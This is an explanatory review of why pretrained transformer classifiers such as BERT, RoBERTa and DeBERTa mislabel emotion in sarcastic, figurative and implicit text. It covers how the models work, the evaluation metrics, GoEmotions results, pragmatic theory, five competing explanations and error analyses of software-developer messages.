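# Why pretrained transformers misclassify emotion in figurative, implicit and context-dependent text

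## How a pretrained transformer classifies emotion, and what it must infer

Affect classification means assigning an emotion, such as joy or anger, or a polarity (positive, negative or neutral) to a text. Companies use it to sort customer feedback and follow opinion on social media, and researchers use it in work on chatbots, online abuse and mental health. Many older systems relied on hand-built lists of emotional words. Since about 2018 the usual tool has been a pretrained encoder, a neural network that turns a whole text into vectors (lists of numbers). Its developers first train it on large amounts of unlabelled text, and other people then adapt it to a specific task using labelled examples. The most common encoders in this research are BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa.

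These models do well on plain expressions of opinion. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compares the large versions of all three on SST-2, a benchmark of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and reports accuracies from 93.2 per cent for BERT to 96.8 per cent for DeBERTa. But the same kinds of model make recurring errors when the feeling depends on sarcasm, metaphor, or who is speaking to whom.

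### From a sentence to a label

A programmer might write to colleagues, "Great, the build is broken again." (A build is the automatic process that turns source code into a working program.) Nearly any colleague would take this as annoyance.

An encoder first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 entries. Every word in the message is common enough to have its own entry, so the message becomes eight tokens, counting the comma and the full stop. BERT adds a special classification token at the front and a separator at the end. Each token then gets a vector, the sum of one vector for the token itself, one for its position and one for the text segment it belongs to. Each vector has 768 numbers in the smaller of the two versions described in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). At this point,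 the word vector for "great" is the same as in "Great work, everyone".

That changes in the next stage. The vectors pass through 12 layers of a transformer, the network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced. Its central operation is self-attention. From each token's vector the layer computes three more, called the query, the key and the value, using matrices whose entries come from training. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for that pair. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the token's new vector is the weighted sum of all the value vectors. For the whole sequence at once:

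$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is their length. Suppose the weights for "great" are 0.5 for itself, 0.3 for "broken" and 0.2 spread over the rest. The value vector of "broken" then makes up three-tenths of the weighted average that becomes the new vector for "great", so this vector differs from the one for "great" in "Great work, everyone". Each layer does this 12 times in parallel with different matrices, then passes every vector through a small feed-forward network.

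*Introduction to Transformers* (2023) contrasts self-attention, which gives every position direct access to every other, with older recurrent networks, which may need several steps to connect two distant words. A transformer can therefore combine information from "great" and "broken" from the first layer on. Whether it uses that information to detect that the words clash depends on the weights it learned in training.

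After the last layer, the vector at the classification token serves as a summary of the whole text. An output layer multiplies this vector by a matrix with one row per label, which produces one number, called a logit, for each label. Suppose the labels are joy, anger and neutral, and their logits are 2.0, 0.5 and 0. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each logit, which gives 7.39, 1.65 and 1, and divides each result by their total, 10.04, to get probabilities of about 0.74 for joy, 0.16 for anger and 0.10 for neutral. The model therefore wrongly predicts joy, the label with the highest probability.

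### Where the weights come from

Pretraining, the first round, needs no human labels. BERT's developers picked 15 per cent of the tokens in ordinary text at random and trained the model to predict them. They replaced eight-tenths of these tokens with a mask symbol and a tenth with random words, and left the other tenth unchanged. Given "the build is [blank] again", the model outputs a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the missing word, and training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss. The text came from a collection of books (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2,500 million words). BERT also learned to predict whether one passage follows another in the source text.

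To predict missing words well, a model must learn a lot about which words occur together. Some of these patterns relate to emotion, since annoyed people choose different words from pleased people. But pretraining doesn't include labels for what the writers felt.

Fine-tuning is the second round of training, on labelled examples of one task. Devlin and colleagues add a single output layer, which for three labels means 2,304 new weights, and then train these together with the existing 110 million. They warn that the summary vector does not meaningfully represent the sentence before this step. The loss is cross-entropy again. It depends on the gold label, which is the label the dataset treats as correct, usually because human annotators chose it. If the gold label for the build message is anger, the loss is $-\ln 0.16$, or about 1.8. If it were joy, the loss would be about 0.3. The correction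 to each logit is proportional to the gap between the predicted probability and the target, so with anger as the gold label, this example pushes joy down with a strength of 0.74, neutral down with 0.10, and anger up with 0.84.

The loss depends only on how well a network predicts the label, so two networks can have the same loss for different reasons. One might predict anger because praise doesn't fit with a broken build, and another because the word "build" occurred mostly in angry training messages. The second network has learned a shortcut, a surface feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what makes the label right.

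RoBERTa keeps BERT's architecture and changes the training. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, trained for longer and in larger batches, used 160 gigabytes of text instead of BERT's 16, and chose new tokens to mask each time a passage was repeated. They dropped BERT's task of predicting whether one passage follows another, and used a byte-based vocabulary that can encode any input. DeBERTa changes the attention step. It gives each token separate vectors for content and position, and computes attention weights from both the words and the distance between them. It uses absolute position only at the end, when it predicts the masked words.

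A later version, *DeBERTaV3* (He, Gao and Chen, 2021), also changes the pretraining task. A smaller network fills the blanks with plausible words, and the main model marks which tokens are replacements. Papers that report results for "DeBERTa" often mean this version. With all these changes, the model still has only text to work with.

### One label or several, and how to score them

Softmax suits single-label tasks, where exactly one answer is right, because raising one probability lowers the others. But people often feel two emotions at once, and many emotion datasets are multi-label. For these, the usual method is to apply a sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, to each logit separately, which gives each emotion an independent probability. The logits from the build message become 0.88 for joy, 0.62 for anger and 0.50 for neutral. With a cut-off of 0.6, the classifier would label the message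 both joyful and angry. Another method is to train a separate yes-or-no classifier for each emotion. *Performance Evaluation of Emotion Classification in Japanese Using RoBERTa and DeBERTa* (Takenaka, 2025) did this for eight emotions.

Takenaka's results also show why researchers in this field distrust plain accuracy. BERT's accuracy on anger was 97.0 per cent, but a program that always answered "no anger" would score about the same, because readers found no anger in about 97 per cent of the Japanese social media posts in that dataset.

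Precision and recall are more informative. Precision is the share of the model's positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that the model finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. A program that always answers "no" scores 0, and BERT scored 0.49 on anger.

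F1 scores for several emotions can be averaged in two ways, and the results can differ considerably. Macro-averaged F1 is the mean of the scores for each emotion, so a rare emotion has the same weight as a common one. Micro-averaged F1 is calculated from the pooled counts for all emotions. Suppose a test set has 90 joyful comments and 10 angry ones. The model finds 81 of the joyful comments and wrongly applies the joy label 9 times, so precision, recall and F1 for joy are all 0.90. It finds 2 of the angry comments and wrongly applies the anger label twice, so precision is 0.50, recall is 0.20 and F1 is 0.29. Macro-averaged F1 is then 0.59, while micro-averaged F1, based on 83 hits, 11 false alarms and 17 misses, is 0.86. *Emotion Classification In Software Engineering Texts* (Imran, 2024) reports a similar gap for RoBERTa on posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers,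 with a micro-averaged F1 of 0.76 and a macro-averaged F1 of 0.60. Surprise, which occurs in 1 per cent of those posts, had an F1 of 0.17.

### What a reader infers

The programmer's colleagues do more than look up word meanings. The philosopher H. P. Grice was the first to study this systematically, and he used the term implicature for what a speaker means by saying something else. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to a party, and she answers that she has to work. Alan knows she isn't going, though she hasn't said so. Grice argued that people expect each other to cooperate in conversation by being truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the occasion requires. Barb's answer is relevant only if work rules out the party. To infer this, Alan needs the meanings of the words, the expectation of cooperation,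 the context (his own question) and some shared background knowledge.

Pragmatic meaning is the broader term and covers whatever a speaker conveys through context and purpose beyond the literal meaning of the words. For example, "You're early" can be a welcome or a reproach, and a guest infers the reproach when the host has wet hair and no shoes.

The build message is an example of sarcasm, in which a speaker complains or mocks by saying something, usually positive, that they plainly do not mean. A reader knows that nobody welcomes a broken build, assumes that the programmer knows it too, takes "again" as a sign that the programmer is losing patience, and concludes that "great" is a complaint. According to Grice, irony works because the speaker breaks the expectation of truthfulness so openly that the hearer looks for another meaning.

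The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry records two objections to that account. Obvious falsity can show that a speaker means something else without showing what, and the falsity may not be obvious. In the entry's example, a truck driver in a blizzard tells a dispatcher in sunny Denver that the weather is lovely. If she has no other news of his weather, she can reasonably take him literally. A classifier that gets only the text is often in the same position. "Great, the build is broken again" contains a contradiction that suggests sarcasm, but a reader has to know about Dave to tell whether "Great, another email from Dave" is sarcastic.

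Figurative language covers metaphor, idiom and irony, including sarcasm. Metaphor describes one thing as if it were another. With "This codebase is a swamp", a reader picks out what could be true of both (slow going, easy to get stuck in) and infers frustration. An idiom is a fixed phrase whose meaning does not follow from its parts. A reader who remembers that "I'm over the moon" means delight has little left to infer. Many idioms began as metaphors and became fixed through repetition, as "go viral" has done within a few decades. Pretraining on large amounts of text should therefore help more with a common idiom than with a fresh metaphor.

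Some texts convey a feeling without figures of speech or emotional vocabulary, which is called implicit polarity. "Forty minutes on hold so far" contains no positive or negative word, but anyone who has waited on the phone infers irritation. A related case is the polar fact, a factual statement about something that most people find good or bad, such as "The download stops at 40 per cent". The reader infers that this is unwelcome, but it is much less clear that the writer has expressed a feeling, and annotation schemes differ on how to label it. Van de Kauter, Desmet and Hoste (2015), in *The good, the bad and the implicit*, count polar facts as implicit expressions of sentiment, while other guidelines label a problem report neutral unless the writer shows some reaction to the problem. The same model output can therefore be correct under one scheme and an error under the other.

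*Improving Language Models for Emotion Analysis* (Bonard and Cortal, 2024) applies Grice's ideas directly to emotion. It adopts a three-way division from the linguist Raphaël Micheli, in which a text can label an emotion ("I am happy today"), display it through exclamations and similar expressions ("Ah! That's great!"), or suggest it by describing a situation ("She gave me a gift"). Labelled emotion can mostly be interpreted through what the paper calls dictionary analysis, in which the receiver decodes a signal using pairings that both sides already know. An emotion word, one that names or strongly suggests an emotion, such as "furious" or "love", is a pairing of this kind.

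Displayed emotion is more ambiguous. "Damn!" usually expresses a negative emotion, but not straight after a surprisingly nice compliment. The dictionary is almost no help with suggested emotion. The paper's example is "The ship has black sails", a flat description that expresses despair to readers who know the Greek story in which black sails signal to Aegeus that his son is dead. Interpreting it takes what the paper calls detective analysis, which means inferring the most likely meaning from the words, expectations about how people behave, and shared knowledge. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, so it gives reasons to expect trouble with suggested emotion but doesn't measure how much trouble trained classifiers have.

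### GoEmotions

Much of the evidence on that point comes from one dataset. In *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) collected 58,009 English comments from Reddit's topic forums, called subreddits, and had people label them with 27 emotions or as neutral. Each comment is between 3 and 30 tokens long. Three raters read each one, and two more joined when the first three had no label in common. Raters could choose several emotions, though 83 per cent of the comments have just one. The raters, all native English speakers from India, did not see a comment's author or subreddit. They had the words and their own general knowledge, but very little of the context that Grice's hearer also uses.

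For training and testing, Demszky and colleagues kept only the labels that at least two raters had chosen. This left 43,410 comments for training, 5,426 for development and 5,427 for testing, according to *Performance evaluation of Reddit Comments using Machine Learning and Natural Language Processing* (2024). The extent of the raters' disagreement is a problem for every score on this dataset.

BERT, fine-tuned on GoEmotions with a sigmoid output, reached a macro-averaged F1 of 0.46. The score rose to 0.64 when the 27 emotions were merged into six broad ones, and to 0.69 when they were merged into positive, negative and ambiguous, so a good part of the difficulty is telling similar emotions apart. In *Emo Pillars* (2025), BERT and RoBERTa models improved on the original 0.46, reaching 0.54 and 0.55. These models had already been trained on other text with the same emotion categories before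 they were fine-tuned on GoEmotions.

In the 2020 results, BERT's F1 for individual emotions varied widely around the average. It was 0.86 for gratitude, 0.80 for amusement and 0.78 for love, which all have obvious marker words ("thanks", "lol", "love"), but only 0.15 for relief and 0 for grief. Demszky and colleagues suggest that some emotions are more verbally implicit and need more context. Their data are consistent with this but don't establish it, because grief's low score could also reflect its rarity in the dataset, where admiration is 30 times as frequent.

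They also list the words most typical of each emotion. Some of these reflect Reddit usage more than general English. "Cake" is in the top five for excitement, presumably because users congratulate each other on their "cake day", the anniversary of opening an account. "Great" is the top word for admiration. BERT's recall for admiration was 0.83 and its precision 0.53, so it found most of the admiring comments, but nearly half of the comments it marked as admiring did not have that gold label. A model that treats "great" as admiration wherever it occurs would produce figures like these, but so would raters who missed some of the admiration, and the scores alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

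## Five explanations for the failures

BERT's low precision on admiration could come from the model or the raters, and errors on sarcasm and implied feeling have other possible causes. Researchers have offered five main explanations. Training on text alone may not connect words with the world or with what speakers intend. Fine-tuning may reward shortcuts. The input may lack information about the speaker, the audience and the earlier conversation. The gold labels may be disputable, so that some apparent errors aren't errors. Finally, the models may be too small, or may have seen the relevant expressions too rarely. Most of these explanations concern something that a human listener has and a classifier may lack.

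### How a listener infers a feeling

The detective analysis that Bonard and Cortal apply to emotion depends heavily on common ground, the information that people in a conversation assume they share. For example, a listener who knows that a compliment came from the speaker's old enemy may not take the speaker's "Damn!" as a sign of pleasure. Bonard and Cortal think that models trained to predict missing words have essentially mastered vocabulary and grammar but have difficulty with this kind of inference.

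A small calculation shows how much common ground can matter. Suppose a speaker says "lovely weather" with probability 0.6 when the weather is good and, sarcastically, with probability 0.1 when it is bad. A listener who considers good and bad weather equally likely beforehand applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{“lovely weather”}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} \approx 0.86$$

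A second listener has seen the forecast and starts with a probability of 0.05 for good weather. The same rule gives 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.095), or 0.24, so this listener concludes that the weather is probably bad and the remark sarcastic. The words are the same in both cases, so a classifier that receives only the words must give the same answer both times.

The calculation assumes that some speakers call bad weather lovely. Kao and Goodman (2015) try to explain why in *Let's talk (ironically) about the weather*. They use a rational speech act model, which treats conversation as speakers and listeners reasoning about each other. The model starts with an imaginary listener who takes every sentence literally. A speaker chooses words according to what this literal listener would learn from them. A pragmatic listener then infers from the words what situation would have led a speaker to choose them.

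In its basic form, the model can't handle irony because it gives zero probability to any meaning that is incompatible with the literal one. *(RSA)²* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues, 2025) proves this. Under this model, someone who hears "The weather is amazing" in a blizzard would have to conclude that the weather is amazing despite the snow.

Kao and Goodman get round this by letting the speaker address different questions. The speaker may want to convey the state of the weather, whether they feel good or bad about it (valence), or how strongly they feel (arousal). The listener doesn't know which, and adds up the possibilities:

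$$L(s, A \mid u) \propto P(s)\,P(A \mid s) \sum_q P(q)\,S(u \mid s, A, q)$$

Here $s$ is the weather, $A$ is the speaker's feeling, $u$ is the utterance and $q$ is the question. $S$ is the probability that a speaker in that situation would choose those words. It is higher when a literal listener would learn more about $q$ from them.

Arousal is essential to Kao and Goodman's model of irony. A speaker who says "The weather is terrible" in brilliant sunshine misstates both the weather and the valence of their feeling, meaning whether it is positive or negative. But terrible and amazing weather both provoke strong feelings, so the sentence accurately conveys arousal, the intensity of the feeling. The listener can see the sun, so infers that the speaker feels strongly about the good weather. When Kao and Goodman left arousal out, their model took the sentence literally.

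To test the full model, they showed nine photographs of weather to 49 people, who rated the weather and how an onlooker would probably feel. These ratings supplied the priors. Another 59 people saw the same photographs, each with a randomly chosen remark, and judged what the speaker thought and felt. The model's predictions correlated with these judgements at 0.96 for valence, 0.86 for the weather and 0.66 for arousal. For valence, a model that used only literal meanings reached 0.45, and one that used only the photographs reached 0.84.

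The scene predicted people's judgements of the speaker's feelings much better than the words did. Pairing words and weather at random exaggerates this difference, because it makes them clash far more often than they do in ordinary conversation. Kao and Goodman also fitted three parameters to the judgements they were predicting. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues later matched human judgements of the weather about equally well without modelling feelings. Their model of the listener instead estimates whether the speaker is being literal or ironic. But they took the probability of irony for each remark from human ratings, and estimating that probability is much of a sarcasm detector's task.

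### Training on text alone

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) make the best-known argument that text alone is not enough for learning meaning. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between forms and communicative intents, which concern something outside language. Understanding an expression, in their account, means recovering the intent behind it. Because text supplies only the forms, they conclude that a system trained on text alone has no way to learn the intents.

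In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns, purely from statistical patterns, to predict how one of them replies. It then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. The octopus handles small talk well. When the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can pass as human by replying "Cool idea, great job!", which used to follow similar messages. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it can't help, because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything in the world. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) defends the related view that speakers' intentions fix what words mean on a given occasion, and that language models can neither form such intentions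 nor interpret other people's.

One reply is to reject the definition of meaning. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that a concept's meaning lies mostly in its relations to other concepts. People know what "postage stamp" means without having considered every possible stamp, including ones made of glass or existing only online, because they know how stamps relate to letters, payment and delivery. Text contains a lot of information about those relations. Another reply is that reference matters but models can inherit it. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it because they belong to a community that uses the name. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), Mandelkern and Linzen argue that models trained on that community's writing may refer in much the same way, according to the summary in *Agentic Large Language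 Models* (2026).

These replies are mainly about reference, which matters more for words like "coconut" than for sarcasm. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) deals directly with intent. It argues that because people with particular beliefs and aims wrote the training text, a model that predicts the next word well has to pick up something about who is writing and why. It cites an experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained an older type of network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. The activation of a single unit predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92 per cent accuracy. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal vectors as input, to detect whether a sender wanted something acknowledged or evaluated. The probes succeeded on six language models, including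 versions that had only been through pretraining.

A formal result gives the sceptics some support. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) consider a learner that can check, any number of times, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. If every expression has the same value in all contexts, the learner can reproduce which expressions are equivalent after a finite number of checks. If values can change with context, no finite number is enough for some languages. The value of "lovely weather" does change with context, but the proof uses artificial programming languages, and Merrill and colleagues make no strong claims about natural languages.

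*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) calls the sceptical view the most commonly accepted one, but in a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, about half agreed that a text-only model could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

The argument is also harder to apply to emotion classifiers, because Bender and Koller exempt systems whose training data go beyond form. Emotion labels arguably do, since they record what readers took a writer to feel. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) also objects to papers that cite Bender and Koller's argument as a finding about how particular models perform, when it concerns what is possible in principle. A version that evidence could refute has to be narrower. It might be that a text-only model, before fine-tuning, contains no usable information about what a writer feels unless the words state it, and that more text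 won't change this. The Amazon experiment doesn't settle whether this is true, because most reviews state their opinion openly. Probes that found sarcasm or implied feeling in a pretrained encoder would be strong evidence against it.

### Shortcuts learned in fine-tuning

An encoder might represent the clash between "great" and "broken" while the classifier built on it uses only "great". If "great" goes with admiration in most of the training comments, relying on that word removes most of the loss. The few sarcastic comments add little to the total, so fine-tuning does little to make the classifier use the clash.

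*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) summarises earlier work by Lovering and colleagues, who found two predictors of how much a feature influences a fine-tuned model: how easily the model can extract the feature after pretraining, and how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data contain. Emotion words should be easy to extract and well supported by the data. Sarcasm should be harder to extract because it depends on a combination of cues, and most datasets contain few examples of it.

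*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) shows how strong the effect can be. The researchers added the word "honestly" to all the excited comments in a subset of GoEmotions, to none of the neutral ones, and to a third or two-thirds of those in between. BERT correctly classified 91 per cent of test comments with the same pattern, but only 20 per cent when they reversed the pattern.

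But an emotion word is real evidence of emotion, unlike "honestly", which has nothing to do with excitement. *The Reliability Paradox* (2024) similarly considers a rule based on "awesome" more likely to generalise than one based on an exclamation mark. Relying on "awesome" becomes a shortcut when the word determines the classifier's prediction regardless of context.

The other half of the explanation is that the pretrained model holds more information than the classifier uses. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) gives an example from artificial counting tasks. A model fine-tuned on data with a misleading cue relied on the cue, but a probe could still recover the count that the model had learned to produce in pretraining. Similarly, Kwon found that probes detected intent in all six models, although three didn't act on it by default. Neither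 experiment used emotion classifiers.

If shortcuts are the main cause, models should classify sarcastic praise as positive and a sad story without emotion words as neutral. Fine-tuning on examples in which emotion words no longer predict the label should also fix much of the problem without changing the pretraining. If it doesn't, or if probes find no information in the encoder that the classifier neglected, shortcuts can't be the main cause.

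### Missing context

Suppose that conversations are split equally between the two settings from the weather example, where the priors for good weather are 0.5 and 0.05. Then 69 per cent of all "lovely weather" remarks refer to good weather. A classifier that sees only the words does best by always answering "good", which is right in 69 per cent of cases. A listener who also knows the setting does best by answering "good" in the first and "bad" in the second, which is right in 83 per cent.

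Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, prove a general version of this. They measure uncertainty as entropy, in bits, and split the uncertainty that an utterance $U$ leaves about the intended meaning $M$ into two parts:

$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

The first part remains even when the listener knows the context $C$. The second is what only the context can resolve. For "lovely weather" in the two settings, the total is 0.89 bits, of which 0.65 remain and context resolves 0.24. When there are $k$ possible meanings, with $k$ greater than two, the accuracy $p$ of any classifier that sees only the utterance obeys

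$$p \le 1 - \frac{H(M \mid U) - H_2(p)}{\log_2(k-1)}$$

where $H_2(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$. With three emotions and 1.2 bits of uncertainty left by the words, for instance, the highest possible accuracy is about 0.69. The ceiling depends on how people use the language, so neither a bigger model nor more training data can raise it. Adding the earlier conversation to the input can, because Cheng and Cotterell count it as context.

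They checked the result on about 905,000 short Mandarin subtitles, a fifth of which leave out a pronoun that viewers can infer. A rule that copied the pronoun if there was one and otherwise guessed "I" was right 85 per cent of the time. Classifiers built on six language and vision-language models did little better, and none exceeded the calculated ceiling of about 93 per cent. A second test used colour names. The theorem also covers emotion, but neither test measured how much of the uncertainty about emotion depends on context.

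Missing context can directly explain a classifier's errors only where the gold label reflects what the writer meant, or where the raters saw more than the classifier did. In datasets such as GoEmotions, the raters didn't see the author or the subreddit either. The classifier's task there is to predict what those raters chose, so lacking the same context can't put it at a disadvantage.

If missing context causes the failures, people who see only the text should do about as badly as the classifier, and both should improve when they get the context. Classifiers should have no special trouble with texts that people easily interpret without context, such as "Great, the build is broken again". If they do, the cause must be something other than missing context.

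### Unsettled labels

Psychologists disagree about what an emotion is, and Bonard and Cortal argue that emotion datasets reflect this disagreement. Basic emotion theory assumes a limited number of innate emotions, such as anger and fear. Psychological constructivism treats feelings as points on continuous scales of pleasantness and arousal, which cultures divide up differently. According to appraisal theory, an emotion depends on how a person evaluates an event. Raters label different things under annotation schemes based on these theories, and Bonard and Cortal think the resulting studies are often impossible to compare.

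Raters can also disagree when they use the same scheme. In Bonard and Cortal's example of appraisal, a mouse in the kitchen frightens Sam, who sees a threat, and angers Maria, who sees an intruder. A rater who reads only "There's a mouse in the kitchen" has to guess whether Sam or Maria wrote it, or choose neutral.

Even a perfect model of readers would score below 100 per cent under these conditions. Suppose 60 per cent of competent readers would call a comment angry and 40 per cent would call it sad. If three randomly chosen readers vote on the gold label, the result will be "sad" about 35 per cent of the time. A model that always gives the more common reading would be marked wrong on about a third of such comments.

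This explanation is easy to check. If unsettled labels cause the errors, the errors should be concentrated on texts where raters disagreed, and new readers who see the model's answer and the gold label, without knowing which is which, should quite often prefer the model's. Unsettled labels can't explain errors on texts where nearly all readers agree on the emotion.

### Too small, or too few examples

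One explanation is that the training method is sound but the models need more text, more parameters or both. An idiom that occurs once in every 100 million words would appear about 33 times in BERT's pretraining text. Because only 15 per cent of tokens are picked for prediction, the model would have to predict any particular word of that idiom only about five times in each pass through the text. Books and Wikipedia articles also contain little of the casual sarcasm found on social media. Fine-tuning may not make up the difference, because datasets like GoEmotions contain few examples of emotions such as grief.

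Piantadosi and Hill report that the relations between words inside language models have come closer to human judgements as the models have improved, which gives some grounds for optimism. Scale may also reduce models' reliance on shortcuts. *Think Twice* (2023), a study of question answering, found that models with more parameters and more pretraining data tended to rely less on misleading features, though with exceptions. But Zhou and colleagues found that larger models weren't reliably more robust to the cues the researchers had planted.

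If this explanation is right, errors should fall steadily as models grow, even with the same input and labels, and they should fall first for common idioms and last for rare ones. An error rate that stayed flat across a large range of sizes would be strong evidence against the explanation. A falling error rate would be harder to interpret, because larger models usually also differ from smaller ones in training data and methods.

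### Which explanations can be true together

The argument about text alone conflicts most clearly with the argument about scale, because Bender and Koller say explicitly that the amount of text makes no difference to their point. In its strongest form, their argument also contradicts the second half of the shortcut explanation, since a classifier can't neglect knowledge of meaning that the pretrained model never learned. However, they leave some room for compromise by accepting that BERT has probably learned a useful but incomplete reflection of meaning.

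The other combinations are possible. Missing context limits how accurate a model can be, and a larger model can get closer to that limit but can't exceed it. Missing context can also make the labels inconsistent, because raters who don't know the situation will each imagine a different one.

Shortcuts and missing context can easily occur together, and they are hard to distinguish. A classifier that has learned only that "lovely" means "good" will label "lovely weather" as "good" whenever someone says it, and so will the best possible classifier if it sees only those words. To tell the two problems apart, researchers need examples in which people can work out the emotion from the text alone, even though the most obvious emotion word suggests a different one.

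## Error analyses of trained classifiers

In an error analysis, researchers read a classifier's mistakes, sort them by apparent cause, such as sarcasm or idioms, and count each group. The counts depend heavily on which mistakes the researchers read and how they sorted them.

### A scheme from software engineering

Novielli, Girardi and Lanubile (2018), in *A Benchmark Study on Sentiment Analysis for Software Engineering Research*, tested three non-transformer tools made for software developers' messages. One looked words up in a list of positive and negative scores, and the other two learned mainly from the words in labelled examples. All three misclassified the same 272 of 4,014 texts, which came from Stack Overflow, the issue tracker Jira, code reviews, and a set of sentences about Java libraries. One researcher noted possible causes for each error, and the team then discussed the results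 and settled on seven categories, listed here from most to least common.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Polar fact | The text reports good or bad news without emotion, but raters marked it positive or negative | "I tried the following and it returns nothing" |
| General error | The tool misses or misreads a cue in the words themselves | "+1 for not being afraid to ask" |
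| Politeness | A courteous phrase may or may not express real feeling | "I'm afraid it wouldn't work once the solution is deployed" |
| Implicit polarity | The writer conveys a feeling in neutral words | "25 hours gone" |
| Subjective annotation | Raters chose neutral although the text expresses an emotion or opinion | none given |
| Pragmatics | Emotional words do not express the writer's own feeling | "some people hate that menu" |
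| Figurative language | The writer uses humour, irony or sarcasm, often in neutral words | "Maybe only one of us should play lawyer" |

Polar facts, the largest category of errors, include few real misunderstandings. For example, a tool that labels "I tried the following and it returns nothing" neutral is counted as wrong, although Novielli and colleagues consider that label correct. Polar facts made up 89 per cent of the errors on the Java sentences and 61 per cent on the code reviews, where raters had followed their own impressions, but only 12 per cent on Jira and 7 per cent on Stack Overflow, where raters had worked from detailed guidelines. This works out to about 30 per cent of all 272 texts.

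Implicit polarity accounted for 12 per cent of the errors. Much of it was anger at other people. Novielli and colleagues suggest that developers who have to follow a community's code of conduct may express their anger in neutral language. One developer tells a colleague that a job is the colleague's and not his own, and puts asterisks around "you". Human readers easily notice the hostility, but a word list contains nothing that would help a classifier detect it.

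Figurative language came last, so its share was at most 12 per cent. Sarcastic praise, at least, seems to have rarely been a problem. A tool that takes it literally will call a negative text positive, but none of the three tools confused positive with negative in more than 3 per cent of the texts in any dataset that had both labels, and on Jira it never happened. Nearly all their mistakes confused neutral with positive or negative. This may be due more to how developers write than to the tools' ability, since sarcasm like "Great, the build is broken again" may be less common on Jira than a dry description of the same problem.

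### Six transformers on GitHub comments

Imran applied the same categories to errors made by six transformers: BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa, a compact variant of BERT called ALBERT, and two models whose pretraining included program code, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. He trained them on four-fifths of a set of 2,000 comments from GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code, and tested them on the rest, with a separate yes-or-no classifier for each of six emotions. All six models gave the same wrong answer in 67 cases. Imran sorted these errors, and a senior undergraduate reviewed the result and resolved disagreements with him through discussion.

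Of the 67 errors, 58 were missed emotions and 9 were false alarms. The dataset has 1,782 emotion labels, so the test set, which is a fifth of it, should contain about 356. All six models therefore missed the same 16 per cent or so of the emotions in the test set, but they shared a false alarm in fewer than one in 200 of the cases where an emotion was absent. The misses may reflect the rarity of the labels rather than the subtlety of the emotions. Each emotion occurs in only 10 to 21 per cent of the comments, and a classifier that can't tell whether an emotion is present keeps its loss low by giving a rare label a low probability. With a cut-off of 0.5, it then predicts that the emotion is absent.

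The largest category, with 29 cases, was general error, in which the models missed cues present in the words. One comment with the gold label surprise begins "i'm actually surprised this didn't get flagged by the analyzer". Another, with the gold label joy, reads "Nice, this is more slick", followed by a thumbs-up. Neither requires knowledge of the speaker or a non-literal reading. General errors made up 10 of the 15 shared errors on surprise, 8 of the 14 on joy and 4 of the 5 on love.

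These failures don't fit the simplest version of the shortcut explanation, in which a classifier relies too much on emotion words, because a classifier that relied on "surprised" would have got the comment right. A shortage of examples is a more natural explanation, since the whole dataset has 328 comments labelled with surprise, of which about 262 would have been available for training. CodeBERT was able to make some use of the word, because it classified this comment correctly once Imran changed the training to give more weight to polar words.

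Implicit polarity came second, with 18 cases. The published example, "Patiently waiting for any updates", has the gold label sadness. Most readers would probably agree that the writer isn't happy, but the text alone gives little reason to choose sadness over impatience or no emotion. Pragmatics accounted for 7 cases and politeness for 3.

Emojis appeared in 13 of the 67 comments, across the categories. One comment says there should be tests and ends with a row of emoji faces screaming in fear, but all six models missed the fear. BERT's vocabulary lacks many emojis, but RoBERTa's byte-based vocabulary can encode any of them and RoBERTa failed too, so gaps in the vocabulary can't be the whole reason.

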